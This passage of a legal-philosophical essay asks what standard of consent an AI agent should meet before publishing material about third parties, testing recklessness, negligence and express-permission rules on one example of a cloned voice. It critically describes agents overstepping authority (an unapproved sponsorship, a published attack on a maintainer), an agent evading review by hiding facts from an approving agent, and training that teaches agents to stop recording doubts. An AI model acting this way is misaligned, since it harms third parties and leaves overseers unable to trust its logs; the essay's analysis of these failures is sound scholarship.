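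The U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) explains when someone who relies on another person's word is reckless. St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, went on television and read out a union member's sworn answers to questions he had asked. One answer falsely suggested that a deputy sheriff had taken money from the union's president. St. Amant had not checked this with others at the union who might have known. Louisiana's highest court called that reckless, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that a publisher is reckless only if he "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of what he published. Failing to investigate is not enough, even if a prudent person would have investigated.

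The Court acknowledged the objection that this test "puts a premium on ignorance", but accepted that to some extent because public debate needs room for honest mistakes. It added that defendants can't win merely by testifying that they believed the story. A judge or jury may disbelieve a publisher who made the story up, relied entirely on an anonymous phone call, or had obvious reasons to doubt his source. Justice Fortas dissented because he thought St. Amant had a duty to check an accusation of crime before broadcasting it.

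St. Amant was in a similar position to Maya's agent, which has her word that Daniel is "fine with it", but he had better grounds for relying on his source. He had known the man for about eight months and had verified other parts of his information. Maya's agent has only one vague remark and an old message in which Daniel agreed to something much smaller.

*St. Amant* also quotes an earlier case that required a "high degree of awareness" that a statement was probably false. This test may be more lenient than the *Model Penal Code*'s, under which a substantial and unjustifiable risk is enough. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 25 percent chance that Daniel would object to the clone. It might not be reckless under the libel test, because it believes that he probably agrees. It could still be reckless under the Code, because a one-in-four chance of putting unwanted words in a colleague's mouth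 is hard to justify for a farewell video. The Code's test is better for an agent, because the Court designed the libel test to protect criticism of public officials.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court extended the recklessness standard to threats. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied and blocked his accounts. A Colorado jury convicted him of stalking under a law whose test was how a reasonable person would react. The Court analysed the messages as threats and set aside the state court's ruling. It held that prosecutors must show the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would find the words threatening.

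Justice Kagan's majority opinion relied on the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech because they fear crossing a legal line. A speaker may worry that they will misjudge how a remark will sound, that a court will misjudge it, or that a defence will be expensive. Requiring proof of purpose or knowledge would protect more speech but let more threats go unpunished, so the majority chose recklessness as a compromise. Justice Sotomayor thought recklessness was too low a bar for threats in general, though enough in this case. Justice Barrett would have required less, keeping a test based on how a reasonable listener would understand the words.

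The compromise fits Counterman's own case poorly. Repeated messages to one person who doesn't want them add little to public debate, so there is less valuable speech to protect. The messages also suppressed speech by leading Whalen, their target, to cancel performances. An agent that freely used people's photographs and voices could similarly lead them to stop posting pictures or recordings at all.

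An agent doesn't fear lawsuits, so any chilling effect would come from its developer's caution and would affect its users. That is a real problem if a user wants help with an article accusing a sheriff of corruption. It matters much less for Daniel, who is a private person and isn't the subject of any public debate. Even in libel law, the Supreme Court has since 1974 let states hold speakers liable for negligence when they defame a private individual.

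### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court has applied these standards to a chatbot's output. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced an invented account in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl had seen warnings that the system could be wrong, as the ABA Journal reports, and concluded that the story was false before acting on it. Walters sued OpenAI for libel.

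On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to the media law blog Inforrm, she gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The court held that he couldn't, because he had not shown even ordinary negligence, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, says it argued that the company leads the industry in reducing such errors and takes great care to warn users about them. The firm says the judge adopted all its arguments.

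That inference is convincing if recklessness means running an unreasonable risk, since a company that took reasonable care did not run one. It is less convincing under *St. Amant*, where recklessness depends on what the publisher actually believed. A company could have better safeguards than all its competitors and still seriously doubt a particular answer. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the opinion as implying that taking steps against invented output always rules out actual malice. If other courts adopt that reading, general precautions could excuse a developer that had specific reasons to doubt an answer.

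The case was also an easy one for OpenAI because only one person received the false statement, and he didn't believe it. According to Inforrm's commentary, written a year after the decision, harder cases are likely to arise when people rely on an AI system's output or spread it widely, and warnings will probably protect companies less once people come to trust these systems more. A warning does even less when consent is the issue, because telling Maya that her agent makes mistakes doesn't make Daniel any more willing to have his voice cloned.

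The court looked for fault in OpenAI, not in ChatGPT. When an agent publishes something on its own, possibly no person had the relevant doubt. Nobody at the developer has heard of Daniel, and Maya may be sincere. A doubt about his consent could have appeared only in the agent's own processing.

### What awareness could mean in an AI system

The hardest objection to this view is that an AI system may be incapable of awareness. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) hold in *Operational Agency* that an AI system cannot have a guilty mind in the criminal law's sense because it is not sentient. If they are right, an agent can't be reckless, and a rule against recklessness would never require it to stop.

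But a rule of conduct doesn't need a guilty mind. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, observes that AI agents can act in ways that comply with or break the law, even though they are not legal persons. The law also treats companies as having intentions, sometimes by attributing a senior officer's intent to the firm. The rule needs some observable feature of the agent that can serve the same function as doubt in a person. It should be present when the agent has registered the risk, absent when it hasn't, and available early enough to change what the agent does.

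Doubt in the agent's written reasoning is the most natural candidate for awareness of a risk. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act. Suppose the agent writes, "The newsletter message doesn't cover a cloned voice, and Daniel may object," and then posts the video. The risk was part of the process that led to the action, and the agent went ahead anyway. This is close to a memo in which an executive noted a danger before approving a product, and it is better evidence than most courts have of what a person was thinking.

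The doubt an agent writes down can still mislead in both directions. An agent might add "the person may not have agreed" as a standard disclaimer to every task that involves a name, in which case the sentence reveals little about Daniel. One way to check is to change the evidence and see whether the doubt changes too. If the agent writes the same sentence when the folder contains Daniel's signed permission for the clone, the sentence doesn't depend on the risk.

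An agent's reasoning is harder to interpret when it contains no written doubts. The written steps may omit things that affected the outcome, so an agent might leave out the voice clone because its processing had already registered a problem with it, yet write nothing about why. An agent can also read a document without noticing what follows from it. Maya's agent has read in the newsletter message that Daniel agreed to an internal newsletter, but it may never have concluded that his permission doesn't extend to a public page.

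Another option is to ask the agent for a probability. If it gives a 40 percent chance that Daniel agrees, it can evidently estimate this from the information it has. A number is easier to compare with a threshold than a phrase such as "may object", and the agent can give one even if it wrote no reasoning.

This method is weak because asking the question may create the doubt. If you ask a careless colleague after the video has gone up whether Daniel might have minded the clone, he may say, "Now that you mention it, probably." His answer proves only that he could have thought of it beforehand, which the law would treat as evidence of negligence. An agent's answer after the event has the same limitation. It may also change with the wording of the question, and a number it gives confidently can be wrong.

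Asking the agent to estimate the chance of consent before it acts solves the problem of timing. If it has to do this before it publishes anything about a real person, the estimate is on record when it decides, and going ahead despite a low number is reckless in a fairly plain sense. Researchers can test whether agents act on the doubts they state.

Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency", a framework for courts to examine an AI system's observable features after it has caused harm. It doesn't depend on what the system writes or answers. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its capacity for prediction as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then map how the developer, the company that deployed the system, the user and any other AI systems contributed to the harm. This would let it divide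 responsibility among the people involved without giving the AI system any rights or duties.

Their opening example shows why courts might want this. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave only a general and lawful instruction, the developer can call its product a general-purpose tool, and a court can't hold the agents liable. Each person involved can plausibly deny knowing about the copying. A court that examined how the agent planned its work and which safeguards it had could still find that somebody made a bad choice in building or deploying it.

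Applying the framework to Maya's agent would mean checking whether the system could predict how people react to having their voices cloned, and whether its developer had built in any check on consent. Training an agent to write less would not easily erase this kind of evidence. But an agent that can foresee a harm may not foresee it on a particular occasion, just as an experienced driver who knows that a child may run after a ball may still fail to notice the ball. If the agent could have foreseen Daniel's objection but didn't, the legal term is negligence. The framework is therefore better suited to judging the people who built and deployed the agent than to showing that the agent was aware of a risk.

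Recorded doubt is the best of these signs for an agent to act on, especially if the system prompts for an estimate before each consequential action. An answer given afterwards and a capacity for foresight mainly show that the agent should have noticed the risk.

### An agent that never considers consent

Suppose two agents receive Maya's request and both post the video. The first notices beforehand that Daniel may not have agreed to the clone, while the second never considers whether he did. Daniel suffers the same harm in either case, but only the first agent breaks the rule, because only it was aware of the risk.

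People are also sometimes blameless under a recklessness standard because they failed to think. But most adults can't help noticing an obvious risk to a colleague, and a jury that hears how obvious it was may not believe someone who denies noticing it. A developer has far more control over what its agent considers. If training penalizes the agent whenever it records a doubt and then goes ahead, the agent can avoid the penalty either by stopping when it has doubts or by no longer recording them. Not recording doubts interferes less with finishing tasks, so a developer could train an agent to do this without intending to.

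The law usually deals with deliberate ignorance through the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the doctrine applies only to someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. A manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The lawyer found no problem, but the Court held that the manufacturer's conduct was equivalent to knowing that it was infringing a patent.

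An agent could do something similar. Suppose Maya's agent records that Daniel has probably not agreed to the clone. It then asks a second agent to confirm that the video is ready to publish, but doesn't mention that the voice is synthetic. The second agent approves the video, and the first cites that approval. The term "wilful blindness" fits this well, and anyone reading the log of messages between the agents could see it.

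Yet the doctrine adds nothing to a rule that forbids recklessness. Anyone who believes that consent is probably missing is already aware of a serious risk, so the rule would stop them whether or not they avoided finding proof. The doctrine matters most under the permissive view, because courts use it to treat some people who lack knowledge as if they had it. Neither the doctrine nor the rule covers an agent that never considers consent.

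The doctrine of wilful blindness is more useful against developers. Suppose a company's tests show that its agent often publishes things about people who have not agreed, and the company removes the consent check so that fewer embarrassing entries appear in the logs. It has deliberately avoided learning about particular cases. A court might hesitate to call this wilful blindness, because the company had no specific belief about Daniel, only a general one about its users. Ordinary recklessness fits better, because the company knew of a substantial risk to people like him and went ahead.

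Holding the company responsible would give it a reason to build a better agent, but the company would still have to decide what the agent should notice. It could require the agent to consider consent before it publishes, shares or generates anything about a real person. That would remove most of the advantage of not noticing a risk. It would also change the view, since an agent that skipped the step would be at fault for something it had failed to think about. The argument for judging agents by what they ought to notice starts from this kind of fault.

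### The recklessness rule and Maya's video

What Maya's agent may do under this rule depends on what it has noticed. If it has compared her remark with Daniel's old message and recorded that neither clearly covers a synthetic voice or a public page, it must not post the full video. It should also leave out the medical leave if it has realized that Daniel might want that kept private, and any agent that understood the note probably would realize this.

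The agent doesn't have to contact Daniel, or even question Maya. It could put the photographs on an internal page without the cloned voice, as long as it has no serious doubt about that version. If it does ask Maya and she says that Daniel recorded the voice samples himself for a public farewell video, that may reduce its doubts about the clone and the page enough for it to go ahead.

If the agent never made the comparison, the rule lets it post everything. It could have read the newsletter message, missed the difference between an internal newsletter and a public page, and published Daniel's cloned voice, relying on "he's fine with it".

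## Acting only on a reasonable belief in consent

Under the negligence view, an agent may act only if it reasonably believes that the third party consents. Neither a sincere belief nor an absence of doubt is enough. Suppose Maya's agent posts Daniel's cloned voice without considering whether he agreed. It would not be at fault under the recklessness rule, but it is under the negligence view, because a careful colleague with the same folder would have noticed that Daniel's old message covered only a newsletter.

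### From honest belief to reasonable belief

English criminal law once accepted any honest belief in consent. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, settled this in the rape case *DPP v Morgan* (1975). The Advisory Group on the Law of Rape (1975), which the Home Secretary appointed after the decision caused widespread public concern, set out the facts. Morgan, a serviceman, invited three younger and more junior men home to have sex with his wife, whom they had never met. They said he had told them she would welcome it and might struggle because that excited her. Morgan denied this. She was asleep when they arrived. She fought and shouted to her sons to call the police, but the men held her down and raped her.

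The trial judge told the jury that a belief in her consent would excuse the men only if they had reasonable grounds for it. A majority of the Lords held this was wrong. Rape required an intention to have sex without consent, or not caring whether there was consent, and a man who genuinely believed the woman consented had neither state of mind. The reasonableness of the belief mattered only as evidence of whether he really held it. The convictions stood because no reasonable jury could have believed these defendants.

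The principle behind *Morgan* is that nobody should be guilty of a grave crime unless they are morally to blame. One can accept that principle and still reject the result, because a man who trusts a husband's account over the woman in front of him is very much to blame, even if he is sincere. Parliament eventually agreed, and under the Sexual Offences Act 2003 a defendant's belief in consent must be reasonable. The court considers all the circumstances, including what he did to find out whether the other person consented.

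### The English offences on intimate images

The same test now applies to intimate images, as the Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) recommended. At the time, to convict someone of sharing a private sexual image, prosecutors had to prove an intention to cause distress. People who shared such images for a joke, for money or for no particular reason escaped conviction. So did some who admitted sharing an image without consent but whose motive prosecutors could not prove. The Commission proposed a basic offence of intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent, whatever the motive.

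The Commission also proposed a defence of reasonable excuse, which the defendant has to prove. It would cover, for example, someone who shares a picture of a sexual assault as evidence for a court when nobody can reach the victim.

Section 66B of the 2003 Act, *Sharing or threatening to share intimate photograph or film*, has applied this approach to sharing since January 2024. It covers deepfakes and other images that only appear to show the person. Courts deciding whether a belief was reasonable must consider "any steps A has taken to ascertain whether B consents". No particular step is compulsory, and consent can be general, so a life model who has agreed to every use of her photographs need not approve each one. Someone who shares an image to humiliate the person in it can't rely on a reasonable belief in consent.

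A man who posts an intimate picture of his former girlfriend while sincerely but carelessly believing that she agreed is not liable under the American civil statute, section 6851, but he commits an offence in England.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* extended the test from sharing images to making them. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create or request a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without their consent and without a reasonable belief that they consent. A person who requests an image can be guilty even if nobody makes it. The Act defines a request as one directed to a person or made available to people. A public reply asking Grok to strip the woman in a photograph easily fits that definition. A private prompt may not, because a chatbot isn't a person. But if the prompt succeeds, the user probably counts as having created the image.

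Developers have had a similar duty since 29 June 2026, when part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence to make or supply a tool, including software, for generating fake intimate images. Whether a tool is "for" that use depends on what a reasonable person would think, so it is arguable whether the offence covers general-purpose chatbots. The maker has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. This defence is close to the good-faith protection that xAI says Minnesota's ban lacks. Internet services that only store someone else's tool are not liable if they didn't know what it was and removed it promptly once they did.

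Schedule 13 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also applies the reasonable-belief test to its offences of taking intimate photographs and copying ones that the sender shared only for temporary viewing. These offences had not come into force by July 2026. The schedule will also move section 66B's definition of a reasonable belief to another section without changing its wording.

All these offences apply to people and companies, and a farewell video is far less serious than a sexual deepfake. But Parliament expects ordinary people to make sure of consent before they share a picture, and they can be imprisoned if they don't. It seems reasonable to expect software to check too when it can do so faster than they can.

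### The duty to find out

Courts use the reasonable-belief test to decide when to excuse a mistake about consent. In *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, Dougherty (2018) argues for a duty that applies earlier, when someone is deciding whether to act. The paper is about sex and the "affirmative consent" policies of American universities, which require a clear yes, but its argument is more general.

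1. Acting responsibly involves more than doing what one already believes is right. It also involves trying to form accurate beliefs about what is right.
2. If an action might infringe a particular person's rights, one owes it to that person to investigate whether it would.
3. Some actions are permissible only with a person's consent. Anyone planning such an action therefore owes it to that person to find out whether they consent, and to what.
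4. Someone who goes ahead without finding out acts as though they were willing to proceed against the person's wishes. That is disrespectful even if the person turns out to be willing.

A person who needs someone's consent for an action must therefore either investigate adequately whether that person consents or not act.

This duty holds whichever theory of consent is true. If consent is a state of mind, as Simons believes, an agent needs evidence about what Daniel is willing to accept. If consent requires communication, the agent needs to know whether Daniel communicated it and what he said it covered. The woman in Simons's example who kisses a willing man on a dare commits no battery, but she violates Dougherty's duty because she did not try to find out whether he was willing. Similarly, an agent that posts the video without considering whether Daniel consents slights him even if he is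 delighted, though far less seriously than if he had been horrified.

How much investigation is adequate depends on the stakes and on how burdensome it would be to look further. In one of Dougherty's examples, Anya emails Brittney to ask whether she can borrow her car. Brittney is happy to lend it but gets distracted before she can reply, and a third woman sneaks onto her account and writes back that it's fine. Anya has done enough, because email is a sensible way to ask about a car and insisting on a visit to Brittney's office would be excessive. Surgery and sex require much better evidence. For sex, Dougherty agrees with the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that the evidence must come from the partner rather than from someone else's report.

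The difficulty of asking matters most for someone who could easily have asked and didn't. Dougherty holds that if further inquiry has no downside, the person has to make it. In another example, a nervous man thinks his partner is probably willing but doesn't ask, for fear of seeming inexperienced. Dougherty considers this awkwardness minor compared with the harm of a mistake. An agent can't be embarrassed, so its questions burden only other people, such as a user it interrupts.

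The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan objects that affirmative consent policies try to improve everyone's communication by punishing people who are not culpable for what really matters, sex without consent. Dougherty replies that failing to investigate is a wrong in itself, but a lesser one that deserves a lighter penalty. The dispute matters less for AI agents because nobody proposes to imprison them. Dougherty also doesn't need to show that people are blameworthy for inadvertent negligence, which some philosophers deny, because a person can knowingly skip an investigation. A developer can do the same by deciding that its agent won't investigate.

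### Ichikawa's criticism

Dougherty later made evidence part of consent itself. *The Scope of Consent* argues that a person's consent covers an act only if the available evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the consent that way, and would still do so after due diligence.

*Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) objects to Dougherty's later view, which makes what I have consented to depend on your evidence. Suppose you ask to use my garden for a small gathering while I'm away. I nod and say yes, but a passing train drowns out my words. You should think that I probably agreed and check to make sure. On Dougherty's view, I have not consented to the gathering, because your evidence isn't good enough. If you then found better evidence of what I meant, the gathering would fall within my consent without my doing anything further. Ichikawa finds this strange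 and thinks it more natural to say that I did consent, and that you would wrong me in a different way by failing to check.

The criticism does not defeat the 2018 argument, since that paper treats the duty to investigate as separate from consent. But it is a useful warning to anyone who designs an agent: if adequate evidence were part of consent, an agent could treat a completed checklist as Daniel's permission. On Ichikawa's view, Daniel can be unwilling even when the checklist is complete. The agent would then have made a reasonable mistake, and it should take the video down as soon as it learns of the mistake.

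Ichikawa also worries about how far such a duty would extend. A doctor who trained abroad may suspect that some patients would refuse foreign-trained doctors. Dougherty's later principle implies that the doctor must ask each patient about this or commit an assault, which seems absurd. A separate duty to investigate would avoid the accusation of assault, but it also needs a limit. A sensible limit is to require the agent to ask only about features of the act that a reasonable person in Daniel's position would want to know about. These clearly include the cloned voice and the public page, but not the choice of font.

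### Why software should meet an objective standard

Dougherty is writing about people, who can notice what they are neglecting. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for a standard of reasonable care on almost the opposite basis, that AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. Many laws make liability depend on what someone intended or knew, so a company could escape them by replacing its staff with software. Ayres and Balkin propose either presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or comparing its behaviour with an external standard of care.

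Courts already do both with people and companies. In contract law, for example, a party's intention is whatever a reasonable person would take it to be. The people and organizations behind the program would remain responsible, and could be liable for what it does on their behalf, for training or supervising it badly, or for offering others an unsafe program.

Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from those who design and use an AI program, even where the law holds a human liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care from humans, as it does from trustees, the program should meet the same standard. Their general rule is that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". If the firm's communications officer would have had to check with Daniel before publishing his voice, the firm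 shouldn't be able to avoid the check by giving the job to software.

Ayres and Balkin also respond to the free-speech argument for a recklessness standard. In their view, current AI programs have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves out of fear. Ayres and Balkin anticipate the reply that audiences have rights too, and answer that American law generally gives speakers and listeners the same protection. This answer is weak because it shows only that listeners get no more protection than speakers, whereas a negligence standard would give them less. The reduced protection would matter to people who want to read an article about a corrupt sheriff, but hardly to people who want to hear Daniel's cloned voice.

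Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a defective product rather than to a careless journalist, because journalists research their sources and models do not. This part of their essay is dated, since Maya's agent does search files and can ask its user questions. The comparison with a careless human assistant therefore fits better than it did in 2024, and it supports their conclusion about the duty of care better than the product analogy did.

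### The Reasonable Agent standard

An engineer can't work out what to build just from being told that an agent should take reasonable care. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, with four requirements.

- **Confirmation before risky actions.** The agent must describe what it plans to do and get explicit approval if the action is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
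- **Openness about uncertainty.** When the agent recommends something that a person may rely on, it must show its sources and how confident it is.
- **Checks during the task.** The agent must regularly verify that it is still pursuing what the user asked for, especially in long tasks and sensitive areas. Limits on the number of actions and permissions that expire are two ways to do this.
- **Reliable records.** The company that controls the system must keep a log of instructions, actions, approvals and permissions that nobody can secretly alter.

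In one of Yao's motivating cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorized the goal but not this way of reaching it, and a confirmation step would have caught this. In another case, a coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some technical operations, such as running commands, but Yao objects that they may not ask before actions that matter legally, such as publishing claims about someone.

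A user can waive some confirmations by putting an agent into an autonomous mode. Yao would count an informed and specific waiver against the user if something goes wrong, but wouldn't let a general permission cover every later act. For instance, the instruction "Send replies autonomously" doesn't authorize an agent to make up accusations.

The log is the main evidence of what happened. In Maya's case it would show whether the agent had opened the newsletter message, what it asked her and how she answered. If the log is missing or selective, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the company that controlled it, or require the company to prove its case. The recklessness rule creates an incentive to keep doubts out of the log, because an agent that records none looks innocent. This approach largely removes that incentive, since under Yao's standard a log with no sign that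 anyone considered Daniel is evidence against the developer.

The standard has a serious gap on consent because its confirmations go to the user. Yao derives them from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared planning, in which partners fit their plans together and keep each other informed. Maya and her agent are something like partners in a plan, but Daniel isn't part of it. If the agent asks, "Post this video to the public page?" and Maya clicks yes, the agent only confirms what it already knew about Maya's wishes. The confirmation helps Daniel only if the agent uses it to ask Maya what he agreed to.

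Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, find that computer science has paid too little attention to third parties because its usual model includes only the agent and the person it works for. They draw on the law of human agents, which gives an agent implied authority to do what it "reasonably understands" the task to require. That authority could let Maya's agent choose a video editor or a caption without asking her, but it can't supply Daniel's permission, because Maya can't give permission on his behalf. The third parties who most concern Riedl and Desai are people who do business with an agent and need to know whom it represents, so even their remedy would do little for a person who merely appears in the product.

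Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard and that users may get into the habit of approving everything. The trigger "affects third parties" is also very broad. Almost every email affects its recipient, and if an agent stopped for each one, its user would soon approve requests without reading them. The trigger would work better if it were limited to acts that plausibly need the third party's consent.

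### Deciding what a reasonable agent would do

Nobody has settled what a reasonable AI agent is. Jurors deciding what a reasonable person would have done can draw on a lifetime of dealing with people. They have no experience of being an AI agent, and agents change too quickly for anyone to form a stable sense of what is normal behaviour for them.

A careful human assistant with the same task and information is a better benchmark for an agent than other agents are. If every company built agents that published first and checked later, comparing agents with each other would make that practice seem reasonable. Most people can also judge whether a careful assistant would have noticed the problem with the newsletter message. The benchmark fits Ayres and Balkin's rule that switching to software shouldn't lower the duty of care. But it is a minimum, because an agent may be able to do things that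 an assistant can't.

Yao partly avoids the question by asking whether a system has certain features, which an auditor can check without deciding whether each action was reasonable. But an agent could ask Maya for approval, keep a perfect log and pass the audit, yet still wrong Daniel by making his medical leave public. The features are useful evidence of care, but they can't replace a judgment about the particular act.

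What counts as a reasonable belief will remain somewhat vague. English courts face the same problem, and the law directs them to consider what the defendant did to find out whether the other person consented. An agent's designers can go further by working through examples in advance, including ones like Maya's, and deciding which steps the agent should take in each.

### An agent that can search everything

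Dougherty's principle that one must inquire when doing so is no burden requires little of people, because their time is limited. An agent might read ten thousand messages in a few minutes for very little money. Taken literally, the principle would require it to search all of Maya's email, the firm's chat records and Daniel's social media before it put his name in a birthday card. If it missed one relevant sentence, anyone who later found that sentence could call the agent negligent.

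Even if a search takes little computing, it may delay Maya and expose other people's correspondence. It is also often a bad way to learn about consent. Asking Daniel one question would settle the matter, while ten thousand old messages may contain nothing about a voice clone. How much inquiry reasonable care requires should depend on how likely the inquiry is to change the decision and how much it would burden everyone involved.

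A practical limit is to hold the agent responsible only for knowing what it has already opened for the task, checking obvious places it has permission to use, and asking the obvious questions. Within that limit, the standard can be stricter than for a human. An agent that read the newsletter message thirty seconds ago can't be excused for forgetting it, as a human assistant who skimmed the folder last week might be.

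### When the inquiry itself intrudes

The duty to investigate is meant to protect the other person, but carrying it out can harm them. Suppose the agent searches Daniel's private messages to see how he feels about being recorded. It may find a reliable answer, but he would probably mind the search more than the recording. If reading his messages also requires his consent, the agent must first find out whether he consents to that, and it can't do so by reading more messages.

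Asking can also reveal information. Spoiling Daniel's surprise is a small loss, but other disclosures can do more harm. If a user who is planning to leave a violent partner asks an agent to collect photographs of the couple's children, writing to the partner for permission could put the user in danger. Even a question to the user can disclose something. The note about Daniel's medical leave is in a folder the whole team can open, but Maya may never have read it. If the agent asks her whether Daniel would mind a mention of his leave, she may learn about the leave from that question.

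Dougherty's duty requires an investigation only if one goes ahead with the act, so in many of these cases the agent can avoid an intrusive inquiry by dropping the part that needs consent. For example, it can omit the medical leave without asking anyone. When it needs to ask, it should start with the least revealing question, usually one to the user about what the person has agreed to. It should contact the third party only with the user's permission, and it should not search someone's private correspondence for signs of consent.

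Dropping the act is a poor answer when the user has a strong claim to do it, as the woman leaving her partner does. But the duty covers only acts that need consent, and keeping photographs of her own children for her own safety isn't plausibly one of them. English law handles some similar conflicts through the defence of reasonable excuse. The negligence view doesn't determine which acts need consent, so it can't resolve these conflicts by itself.

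### What Maya's agent should do

On this view, the agent should not post the video as instructed, because a careful colleague would have noticed that "He's fine with it" doesn't mention the voice clone or the public page. This holds even if the agent didn't notice.

The agent can assemble the photographs while it asks Maya whether Daniel agreed to a synthetic version of his voice on a public page, and whether she has a message from him saying so. If she forwards one, the agent can go ahead. She might instead reply that they discussed it over lunch, that she played him a sample, and that he laughed and told her to use it. That account is specific and first-hand, and the video is friendly, so the agent can reasonably believe her unless something in the folder contradicts her, or she is his manager and he may have felt unable to refuse. The same account would not be enough for an intimate image.

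If Maya only repeats that Daniel is fine with it, or says that the video is a surprise, the agent should leave out the clone and keep the photographs on an internal page. It could also offer to write to Daniel if she is willing to give up the surprise. In every version, the agent should leave out the medical leave and not ask her about it.

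## Requiring the person's own express permission

On the strictest view, some acts require a statement from the third party, and the user's word is never enough. If Maya says that Daniel heard a sample of the clone over lunch and told her to use it, the negligence view allows her agent to believe her. The strict view still requires the agent to hear from Daniel, even if it is 95 percent sure he agrees, because Maya's account, however detailed, is only a report of what he said.

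### Why consent has to be observable

Bolinger offers the best philosophical support for this view. Her surgeon example is meant to show why consent must be observable. She imagines a "world without consent", where an operation is permissible if the patient stably and autonomously wants it, and wrongs him if he doesn't. But people often misjudge what they want. If the patient realises halfway through that he didn't want the operation, the surgeon will have seriously wronged him and may owe him compensation.

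More assurances from the patient would reduce her risk but not remove it. Consent removes the risk, but only if she can tell that he has given it. Bolinger therefore compares consent to promising, where someone who says "I promise" without meaning it has still promised.

This account allows people to consent by accident, so Bolinger limits which behaviour may count as communicating consent.

- **Publicity.** Most people in the community must know that the behaviour signals consent, and expect others to know it too.
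- **Burdens.** People who don't want to consent must generally be able to avoid the behaviour without undue cost.
- **Good faith.** Nobody may rely on a signal that their other evidence undermines. If a mistake would be costly and would fall mostly on the other person, they must also seek a stronger signal when one is easily available.

In ordinary circumstances, telling a flatmate that he can borrow your car and where the key hangs meets all three conditions. Flirting is at most a weak signal of willingness to have sex. Bolinger holds that relying on it is impermissible because anyone can ask.

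These limits rule out some convenient assumptions about when people have consented to uses of AI. Posting a photograph of yourself doesn't communicate consent for strangers to edit it, as Grok users did with other people's photographs. Few people understand posting that way, and if it did communicate consent, you could only avoid consenting by keeping your face off the internet. For the same reasons, recording a podcast doesn't communicate consent to a voice clone. Silence doesn't communicate consent either, because Daniel can't object to a video he has never heard of.

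### From Bolinger's argument to a rule for agents

Bolinger also describes a case that closely resembles a user's report. A nurse hands a doctor a consent form with the patient's signature and says he saw the patient sign it, but there has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed nor wants the surgery. Bolinger thinks that if the doctor operates, she is blameless because she had excellent reason to believe the nurse, but she still wrongs the patient and owes compensation because the patient did nothing to communicate consent. Maya's "he's fine with it" is weaker evidence than the nurse's word, because it comes without a form. If Maya is mistaken, her agent may have an excuse, but it doesn't have Daniel's permission.

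However, Bolinger does not defend the strict rule for AI, and her argument doesn't establish it. She holds that communication is sufficient for consent and leaves open whether it is necessary. If Daniel did tell Maya over lunch to use the clone, he communicated his consent, and the agent wrongs nobody by making the video, even though it has only Maya's word that he did. The mix-up shows that a false report gives no permission, but not that an agent should ignore reports that are probably true.

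The strict rule depends on a further premise, that for certain acts an agent shouldn't risk even a blameless mistake. Bolinger's good-faith limit supports this premise when the third party would bear most of the harm and is easy to ask. Dougherty already accepts a similar rule for sex, where the evidence of consent must come from the partner. The argument is weaker when the third party is hard to reach or the possible harm is small.

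A strict rule is also easier to apply. An auditor can quickly check whether an agent's log contains a statement from Daniel about his voice, but needs judgment to decide whether the agent reasonably believed that he agreed. And an agent trying to finish its task can't get around the rule by overestimating the chance that he agrees.

### Laws that ask for the person's own permission

Article 7(1) of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization that relies on consent to use personal data to "be able to demonstrate" that the person consented. The person must have consented through a statement or a clear affirmative act.

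The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to the phone company Orange Romania in 2020. The company kept copies of customers' identity documents, and its sales staff ticked the consent box themselves before customers signed the contract. The Court held that such a contract did not demonstrate valid consent. An agent that records "consent obtained" because its user said so does much the same as those sales staff. But Article 7(1) applies only to organizations that rely on consent, and the GDPR offers other grounds for using personal data.

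In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. The version that senators introduced in 2025 covers "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person. A living adult could license a replica for no more than ten years at a time, and only in a document that describes the intended uses reasonably specifically and is signed by the adult or an authorized representative. Maya's remarks about lunch therefore could not count as a licence.

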